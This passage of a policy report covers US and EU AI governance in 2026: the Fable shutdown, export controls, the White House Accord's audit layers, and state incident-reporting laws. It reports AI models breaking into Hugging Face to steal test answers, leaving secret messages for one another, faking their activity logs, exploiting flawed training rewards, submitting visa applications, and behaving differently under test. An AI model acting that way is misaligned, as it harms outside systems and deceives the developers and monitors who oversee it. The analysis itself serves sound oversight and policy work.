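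CAISI's technical knowledge seems to have had little influence on the June shutdown. The center had apparently tested Anthropic's model days earlier, and officials briefed its director, Chris Fall, on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among Bessent, Sacks, Lutnick, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. CAISI was well placed to answer the technical question of whether Fable gave attackers anything that weaker models did not, but the only published comparison comes from Anthropic. Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, though if they had reached that view by June 12, it did not prevent the shutdown.

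The center's independence has become more doubtful. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It still issues some documents, including draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

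In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law, making the center harder for a president to close, and allow it $20 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, considers $26 million the minimum for a useful center. According to FedScoop, the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need.

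### Whether this amounts to licensing

On paper, the June order creates no licensing system, but the government's conduct in the following weeks looked quite different.

| Question | Under the June 2 order | In June and July |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | Nobody; developers may take part | Anthropic, by a letter to that company alone; OpenAI, by request |
| What triggers the duty? | Strong hacking skills on a classified benchmark | A reported jailbreak for Anthropic; a planned launch for OpenAI |
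| What must the company do? | Offer up to 30 days of access, if it takes part | Keep foreigners from using the models; launch only to a few partners |
| Who checks? | The NSA and other agencies | Commerce, with the White House and Treasury closely involved |
| What follows a breach? | The order sets no penalty | Penalties under export law for Anthropic; nothing stated for OpenAI |

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing because the government decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, but the government had just blocked Anthropic's two newest models. A leading developer that hopes for federal contracts, or fears a similar letter, is unlikely to refuse a "voluntary" review.

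The government describes its role more modestly. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the signing, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models. Sacks, who had opposed the earlier draft, said that the shorter window would let companies comply without delaying their releases, and that the order concerned only models with a large jump in hacking ability. On this view, the action against Fable resembles a product recall, because officials learned of a specific danger, stopped the product and allowed it back once the company had fixed the problem. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

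The comparison with a recall fits Fable, which Anthropic had put on sale without asking permission. It doesn't fit GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had not yet released the models to the public and the government had announced no defect in them. From June 26 to July 8, OpenAI was in practice waiting for approval. Two companies' experience over less than a month is too little to show that a permanent system exists, and the unpublished framework may have made reviews more predictable since. But a company planning a launch would be unwise to assume it can ignore the government.

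The arrangement is harsher than ordinary licensing in one respect. Companies outside the framework cannot read the standards and design their models to meet them, as an aircraft manufacturer can with airworthiness standards. Even inside a participating company, most researchers lack a security clearance, so they may not know whether the model they are training will count as covered. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the order a mistake partly for this reason. He also doubted that intelligence agencies could do much in 30 days to make a model safer.

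### The legal authority

In May, before the order, Ball and Frazier looked for a law that would let the president force companies to submit models for testing. They considered the Defense Production Act, which President Biden had used in 2023 to require AI testing. One part of the act lets the government gather information from companies, but the government usually uses this power to find weak points in supply chains, for instance by inspecting a firm's records. Handing over an entire model for examination does not fit that purpose well. They thought emergency economic powers and the Communications Act of 1934 were even less suitable.

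Their list did not include export control law, which Lutnick used five weeks later. The Commerce Department can tell a company in a private letter that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers. Lutnick's letter therefore used an existing power, and it literally required a license, though for exports rather than releases. Because it treated access by any foreigner as an export, and Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, it had the same effect as a ban on release.

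It is doubtful that the law reaches that far. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies several novel steps. Commerce appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, where an earlier rule had covered only its weights. It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, though it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think it lacks that power now. Finally, the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but covered every foreigner, including Canadians.

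An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority. The controls lasted 18 days, far less than courts usually need to settle a new legal question. A government can therefore use a power it may not have, get the changes it wants and withdraw the order before a judge rules on it. The developer has little reason to sue if it expects to need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

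Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary alternative in which developers would give CAISI two or three weeks to test a model before release. If tests showed a serious danger to computer systems, CAISI would warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which could draw on an existing fund to help hospitals, local governments and companies protect themselves. Ball and Frazier expected developers to agree because none would want to be blamed for an attack after skipping the tests.

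This plan has a clear legal basis and gives the government something useful to do with the results, but it would not have resolved the dispute over Fable. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch. Amazon's technique became a problem only afterwards. Any system of testing before release therefore also needs a rule for dangers that appear later, including how serious a jailbreak must be before the government may withdraw a model. Anthropic and several other companies have begun to draft a severity scale based partly on how much a jailbreak adds to what weaker models can already do. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on that measure.

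### Secret decisions and favoritism

Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration since February, when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security notes that some observers suspected retaliation when Commerce then restricted only Anthropic's models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, because it shows that officials were worried about more than one company. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order that took effect immediately. The difference may reflect the jailbreak, Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable voluntarily, or the earlier conflict. Outsiders can't tell which without the government's evidence.

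The Center for American Progress worries about worse cases. A president could delay one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other. These examples are hypothetical, but they are a fair test of the rules because the government could do either without breaking a published standard or giving a public reason.

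The case for secrecy is stronger for the test questions than for the decisions. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed test of hacking skills might help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the level that triggers a review, the time limit or the grounds for a refusal. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, suggested that the NSA keep its questions private but let anyone submit a model for scoring. A developer could then find out before launch whether its model would need a review.

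Several parties would accept a power to block models if Congress set its limits. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction to be temporary, disclosed, open to court review and possibly subject to a congressional override. On the day Fable was blocked, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. A company whose model is blocked would want to know within days what the government had found and would require to lift the block, and to be able to go to court if the government didn't answer.

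## The White House Accord and its outside auditors

On September 29, 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the first break-in, President Trump and leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text is one page long, followed by a page of signatures. The accord's most important promise is that each company will have an outside auditor or evaluator check whether its safety controls work.

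*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House has since named SpaceX, which owns xAI, in xAI's place. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft lets CAISI test its models before release and Amazon makes the best American open-weight model. No Chinese company signed either.

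Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people in almost every field, but in the accord's title it means AI of any kind. An order Trump gave on the day of the signing made this the official usage, so the term now covers simple systems such as spam filters as well as models such as Claude. The accord's commitments concern only companies that train and deploy frontier models.

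### Four layers of control

The signed page is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of it. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
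2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer improves on most safety frameworks because it applies before release, when the break-ins of 2026 happened. The fourth has the safety team report to independent directors, which gives it someone else to warn when executives don't listen. An example of that problem came to light on the day of the signing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

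The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time".

### The task force and its dates

The accord contained no deadlines. On the day he signed it, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

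The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15 and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. Counted from that meeting, the deadline is about February 12, 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability".

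The task force had already taken its first "action" after an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force also told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

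On December 3, task force members met the six companies and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) gives in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Date | What each company will do | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Agreed |
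| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Committed |
| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

The wording of the last promise comes from the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work or for companies to fix the faults that auditors find. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on December 31 and receives its first report in 2029 will have met its commitment. The order of the dates is also awkward, because each company will hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would presumably use. The board committees may also review compliance before any audit has produced results.

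### What an audit would have to settle

Auditors have checked company accounts for more than a century, and comparing the accord with their work shows what it leaves undecided. The middle column describes companies listed on American stock exchanges.

| Question | Audit of a listed company's accounts | Audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| What is the standard? | Accounting rules that an outside body writes | Whether controls operate "as intended" |
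| What can the auditor see? | The books and the staff; executives may not mislead the auditor | Whatever the contract allows |
| Who chooses and pays? | Independent directors choose; the company pays | The company hires the auditor; who decides within it is open |
| Who reads the result? | Anyone, because the auditor's opinion is public | The board committee |
| What follows a failure? | Regulators can reject the accounts, and investors can sue | The company should fix the problem |
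| Who checks the auditor? | A public oversight board | Nobody |

The choice of standard matters most. If controls only have to operate as intended, a monitor designed to read 1% of what a developer's AI agents do each week would pass as long as it reads that 1% reliably, even if an agent breaks into a bank during the other 99%. If controls must ensure that models never hack outside systems, as a strict reading of the first layer requires, then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would all have failed in 2026. A useful standard would lie between the two, for example by requiring every test of a model with reduced safeguards to run under a monitor that can block the model's actions.

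Auditors' access is harder to arrange in AI than in accounting. Even Anthropic's first search of its records was incomplete, so an auditor who saw only policies and a few samples would probably have missed the break-ins altogether. Auditors also need versions of the models without their usual filters, and private conversations with staff. Unlike the inventory an accountant counts, a model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested.

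In accounting, a scandal led to new rules on who chooses auditors and what companies can pay them for. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by giving the choice of auditor to independent directors and banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

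An experiment in India suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make them more honest. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much of the effect came from the method of payment.

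The six companies could copy this by paying into a fund that a public body uses to hire and assign the auditors. It would work less well than in Gujarat because few organizations understand frontier models well enough to audit them. Some of those organizations also depend on the developers' goodwill for access to the models, so they could have reason to be lenient even if the fund paid them.

The fourth question is fairly easy to answer. Publishing the full report might help an attacker or a competitor, so the auditor could give it to the board committee and CAISI and publish only a summary. Outsiders would need the summary to state at least the scope of the audit, what the auditor could not examine, and any serious fault the company had not yet fixed.

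### Levels of audit, and the market for them

An "external audit" can mean two weeks of reading documents or a permanent team inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between kinds of audit. At the lowest level, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, auditing is continuous and would be reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Under the accord, a company can choose any level, or an audit that falls short of the first.

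Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could fulfill the same commitment with audits of very different rigor, because the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls and agree on a scope that leaves out the main dangers. Customers could then mistake a favorable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start and to face independent review of their work.

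Her company sells such audits. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also written by someone who sells them, calls for rules partly because careful auditors could otherwise lose work to careless ones. Rules on qualifications would also help established firms by keeping out newcomers, but the concern is reasonable. A company that spends billions on training would care far more about a finding that delays a release than about the fee for a thorough audit, so auditors may compete more on leniency than on price.

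Desai reports that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, now offers a technical certification of AI agents, with new tests every quarter, alongside its usual examination of a company's controls. Even that may be too slow for frontier AI. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, so customers may be using a new model by the time an auditor has finished auditing the previous one. An audit of the company's procedures, such as how it isolates its tests, would stay relevant for longer than an audit of a single model.

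### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined later. One commitment was to have independent experts do some of the testing before release, so the promise of outside scrutiny is not new. In May 2024, 16 companies pledged in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later.

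| Promise | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All eight White House commitments of 2023 | 16 companies | Average score a little over 50%; the best, OpenAI, 83% |
| Protecting model weights, one of the eight | The same 16 | Average score 17%; 11 companies got zero |
| Publishing a safety framework, Seoul 2024 | 20 companies | 12 had published one by March 2025 |

The first two rows come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by Wang, Huang and colleagues, and the third from a count by the testing group METR. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it got no credit for doing so. The scores therefore understate what companies did, perhaps by a lot for security.

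The six signatories of the accord have a better record than the rest. All six had published a framework by March 2025, although xAI's was a draft. xAI promised to finish it within three months and took about six. A month after the Paris deadline, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety documentation, which it published some weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google said it was honoring them. No government penalized a company for publishing late or not at all.

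Companies seem to mostly keep the promises that outsiders can easily check. Nearly all the leading developers published a framework, which anyone can confirm, but hardly anyone outside a company can check how well it protects its model weights. If this pattern holds, all six companies will announce an auditor at about the promised time, but the audits will vary widely in quality.

### The case for the accord, and against it

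Speed is the accord's clearest advantage. The companies signed it within ten weeks of the first disclosure and had agreed on dates nine weeks later. The European Union took more than four years to get from a draft AI law to duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a treaty that included China could take longer still. All six companies made the same promises, so none loses customers to another signatory by keeping its promises. David Sacks, who now advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu.

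The accord's obvious weakness is that it has no penalties and no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The task force can summon companies and publish dates, but it has no power under the accord to punish a company that misses them. It may also lack the will to do so. The Straits Times reports that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The public may want more than self-policing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

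The critics slightly overstate the point, since existing law could punish some broken promises. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and has done so over broken promises in published privacy policies. A developer that advertised an independent audit it never had would take a real legal risk, especially as the agency's chairman helps lead the task force. But the FTC can do little about a weak audit that the company describes accurately. Only a minimum standard would prevent weak audits, and some American bills would create independent verification bodies to apply one.

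The accord is better than no agreement, as long as it doesn't become a reason to avoid passing a law. Its four layers would make a reasonable first draft of that law, but lawmakers would have to specify who may audit, how often, against what standard and with what penalty. They could learn from the first round of audits which of these details cause trouble.

### What to look for in early 2027

Defenders and critics can both expect the companies to meet the deadlines, because hiring a firm and holding a meeting are easy. Meeting them will therefore be weak evidence that the accord works. A missed deadline would be more informative, because it would show whether the White House responds.

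The contracts and standards will provide better evidence. The critics' case will look stronger if the six companies each write their own standard and keep it private, or if they hire auditors who helped design their controls. If the companies instead publish a common minimum standard and let auditors test models with reduced safeguards, the defenders' case will look stronger. In mid-February, the task force may recommend turning the third layer into law, as the accord allows.

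The best evidence that the accord works would be an audit that found a serious fault and led a company to postpone a release or change how it trains its models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a case has a 40% chance of becoming public by the summer if the accord works and a 5% chance if it does not. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the accord works should be about 89% confident after seeing one. If none appears by the summer, confidence should fall only to about 39%, since a thorough audit might take longer.

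## Disclosure and incident-reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require the largest AI developers to write down how they handle the worst risks, follow what they have written, and report certain incidents to an authority. Companies can be fined under these laws (from January 2027 in New York) for breaking promises very similar to some in the White House Accord, which has no penalties. The two American laws let developers decide almost entirely for themselves how much safety is enough.

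In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a less strict bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. An earlier version of SB 53 had passed the state Senate by 37 votes to none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

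*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that a legislature may lock in the wrong rules if it acts early and leave people unprotected if it waits. The law is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and government bodies check what the companies say.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and much of the act now matches SB 53 word for word.

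The European Union's AI Act states its duties for the most capable models in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the act, while a company that does not sign must show this in some other way.

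### What each law requires

The two American columns are based on the texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same | More than 10^25 operations, or any model the EU's AI Office designates |
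| Who has the full duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | Any company that offers a covered model in the EU |
| Safety framework | Write it, publish it, follow it, review it yearly | The same, but "in detail" | Assess and reduce risks; signatories of the code also write a framework |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
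| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who manage the gravest risks | No special rule | General EU whistleblower law |
| Enforcer | Attorney general; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
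| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties on August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties depend on what someone uses a system for, such as choosing whom to hire. The rules for general-purpose models are a separate part of the act, and their dates did not change, though models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendment has no bearing on the American dates. (CSIS has SB 53 starting in 2027, but the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) confirms that it took effect in 2026.)

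The tenfold difference in the size threshold affects many models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI knew of three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about 15 trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. This also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

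Both American laws also cover smaller companies that train a model above the threshold. These companies must publish basic facts about each new model and report incidents, but the main penalty clauses apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up below that level that trained a frontier model with borrowed money would therefore face no fine under those clauses for failing to report an incident.

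New York also requires large developers to file a statement with the new office every two years, naming their main owners and someone who will answer the state's questions, and to pay a share of the office's running costs. The office can write rules, including new reporting duties, so it could correct some faults in the law without new legislation.

SB 53's whistleblower rules are detailed but protect few people. A company may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who warns the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reports a danger monthly updates on their response. But the term "covered employee" includes only people whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created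 Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for this narrow definition. A sales engineer who came across the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. New York lawmakers removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act entirely. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity because such protection costs little and researchers consider it highly effective.

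### A break-in during testing

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, when all these laws apply, a developer discovers that a model it was testing broke into another company's computers and did $2 million of damage, but nobody was hurt. Does the developer have to tell anyone?

In California and New York, the answer depends on the term "critical safety incident", which both laws define in the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident require serious harm to have happened already, and the example fits none of those three. Two cover deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a loss of control. The third covers a catastrophic risk that has come true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

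The fourth kind, which requires no injury, occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied these conditions to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. They thought the models might have been deceptive, since the models got around restrictions to steal the answers to a test. The second condition was arguably met because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third was the hardest to satisfy because the damage was far from catastrophic. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

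California officials agreed. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

The case for a report became stronger after the hearing. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published the results of their investigation. According to Mission Local, the models had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a clear way to deceive a developer's monitoring. The third condition is still open to argument, and a company would not have to report if its lawyers defeated any one of the three.

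In Europe, the developer would probably have to report to the AI Office by March 6, because the Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. The developer could argue that the breach was not serious, or that the duty does not cover a model it has not yet put on the European market. But the code asks companies to assess a model at several points, including during development, so a company that sells other models in Europe would take a risk by not reporting.

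| What happened | California | New York | EU, for signatories of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in, $2 million of damage, nobody hurt | No report | No report | Probably by March 6 |
| The same, and the model faked its logs | Arguably by March 16 | Arguably by March 4 | Probably by March 6 |
| Break-in at a hospital that injures a patient | Probably by March 16, or March 2 if others are in imminent danger | Probably by March 4, or March 2 if others are in imminent danger | By March 6 at the latest |

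The 24-hour rule in the American laws applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But on a literal reading, a break-in that endangers hospital patients counts as a critical safety incident only after someone is hurt, unless the model also deceived its developer.

The deadlines also depend on when the company discovers the incident. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Anthropic learned of a January break-in only when it searched its records in the summer. Because California counts its 15 days from discovery, a company that monitors its models poorly has longer to report an incident after it happens.

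The public would not learn of the break-in through any of the three laws. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous summaries, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. The EU also keeps reports confidential, although Arnold and Llerena note that it can share them with foreign governments that sign a confidentiality agreement. In the summer of 2026, people heard about the break-ins because the companies chose to disclose them.

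Even a compulsory report would give officials little information. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The most useful finding about the Hugging Face case came later, from OpenAI's investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, models increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their tools failed, and that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded them for it. A company could omit such a finding and still meet the reporting requirements in both states.

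### Enforceable promises, but no minimum

Before these laws, a company that ignored its own safety framework mainly risked its reputation. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model. A delay like Google's in publishing safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 could now bring a penalty of up to $1 million in California.

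The laws also give officials some information about models that the public can't use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This matters because companies use their best models themselves before they sell them. In August, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra had crossed a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI announced this voluntarily. If it hadn't, the summary might have been the state's first warning.

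The word "any" weakens this duty. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report on its risk assessments but no law sets minimum requirements for them, it has a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring the company to explain in its framework how it assesses internal use, but it lets the company decide how thorough the assessment should be.

The California and New York laws both require a developer to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but neither law sets the thresholds itself. Suppose one developer promises outside testing of every new model before release, and another promises this only "where appropriate". If both release a model without an outside test, only the first has clearly broken the law. A company's lawyers will therefore prefer vague promises to strict ones.

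In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following its own framework. OpenAI disputes this. According to Fortune (Nolan, 2026), the company said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the model's safety report was meant to clarify it. If a court accepted that kind of defense, a developer could escape a penalty because its own framework was unclear.

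SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore allows retreats like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to give up its promise to stop training without adequate safeguards, though having to disclose them may embarrass the company.

The European act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. The AI Office can demand documents, test models and, if necessary, have them withdrawn from the European market. In principle, these rules set a minimum level of safety, but the act does not define how much risk is too much, so the minimum will be whatever the AI Office can defend in court.

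The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue, while the European maximum is $1.5 billion, or 3%. If testing for another month would lose a developer $100 million in sales, a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision whether to keep testing. The deterrent is somewhat stronger than that figure suggests, because prosecutors might find several violations in one release and customers might care about a public lawsuit, but it is still small compared with the cost of a delay.

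### What has happened so far

The leading American developers had safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so the duty to publish changed little for them. It is harder to find out whether they follow them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

No one outside the government knows how many incidents companies have reported. California has set up its confidential reporting channel, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the first anonymous summary is not due until January. If companies interpret the law as officials do, that summary would not include the summer's break-ins. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the break-ins triggered SB 53, and that OpenAI has since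 asked the state to make the law stricter.

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI break-in, and Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. Attorneys general can usually demand documents under ordinary consumer protection law, and this power may matter more here than SB 53 because a subpoena can cover what the company knew before the attack. The investigators from METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI responded to the warning signs. They studied only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May.

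The AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2, and it does not appear to have done so yet. It is too early to conclude that the office is reluctant to act. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, the Commission took about two years from opening its case against the social network X to issuing the first fine in December 2025. At a similar pace, a European penalty for a break-in in 2026 might not come until 2028 or later, when the model involved will probably be obsolete.

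In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside scrutiny of AI. SB 813 lets the state certify independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Newsom also issued an executive order that month calling for proposals to update the state's safety laws. Its reasons included AI agents that had defeated security measures and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products.

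According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the proposals, published on November 18, recommend that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would widen incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Together, the proposals go beyond SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide how much of this becomes law.

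### Too weak or too heavy

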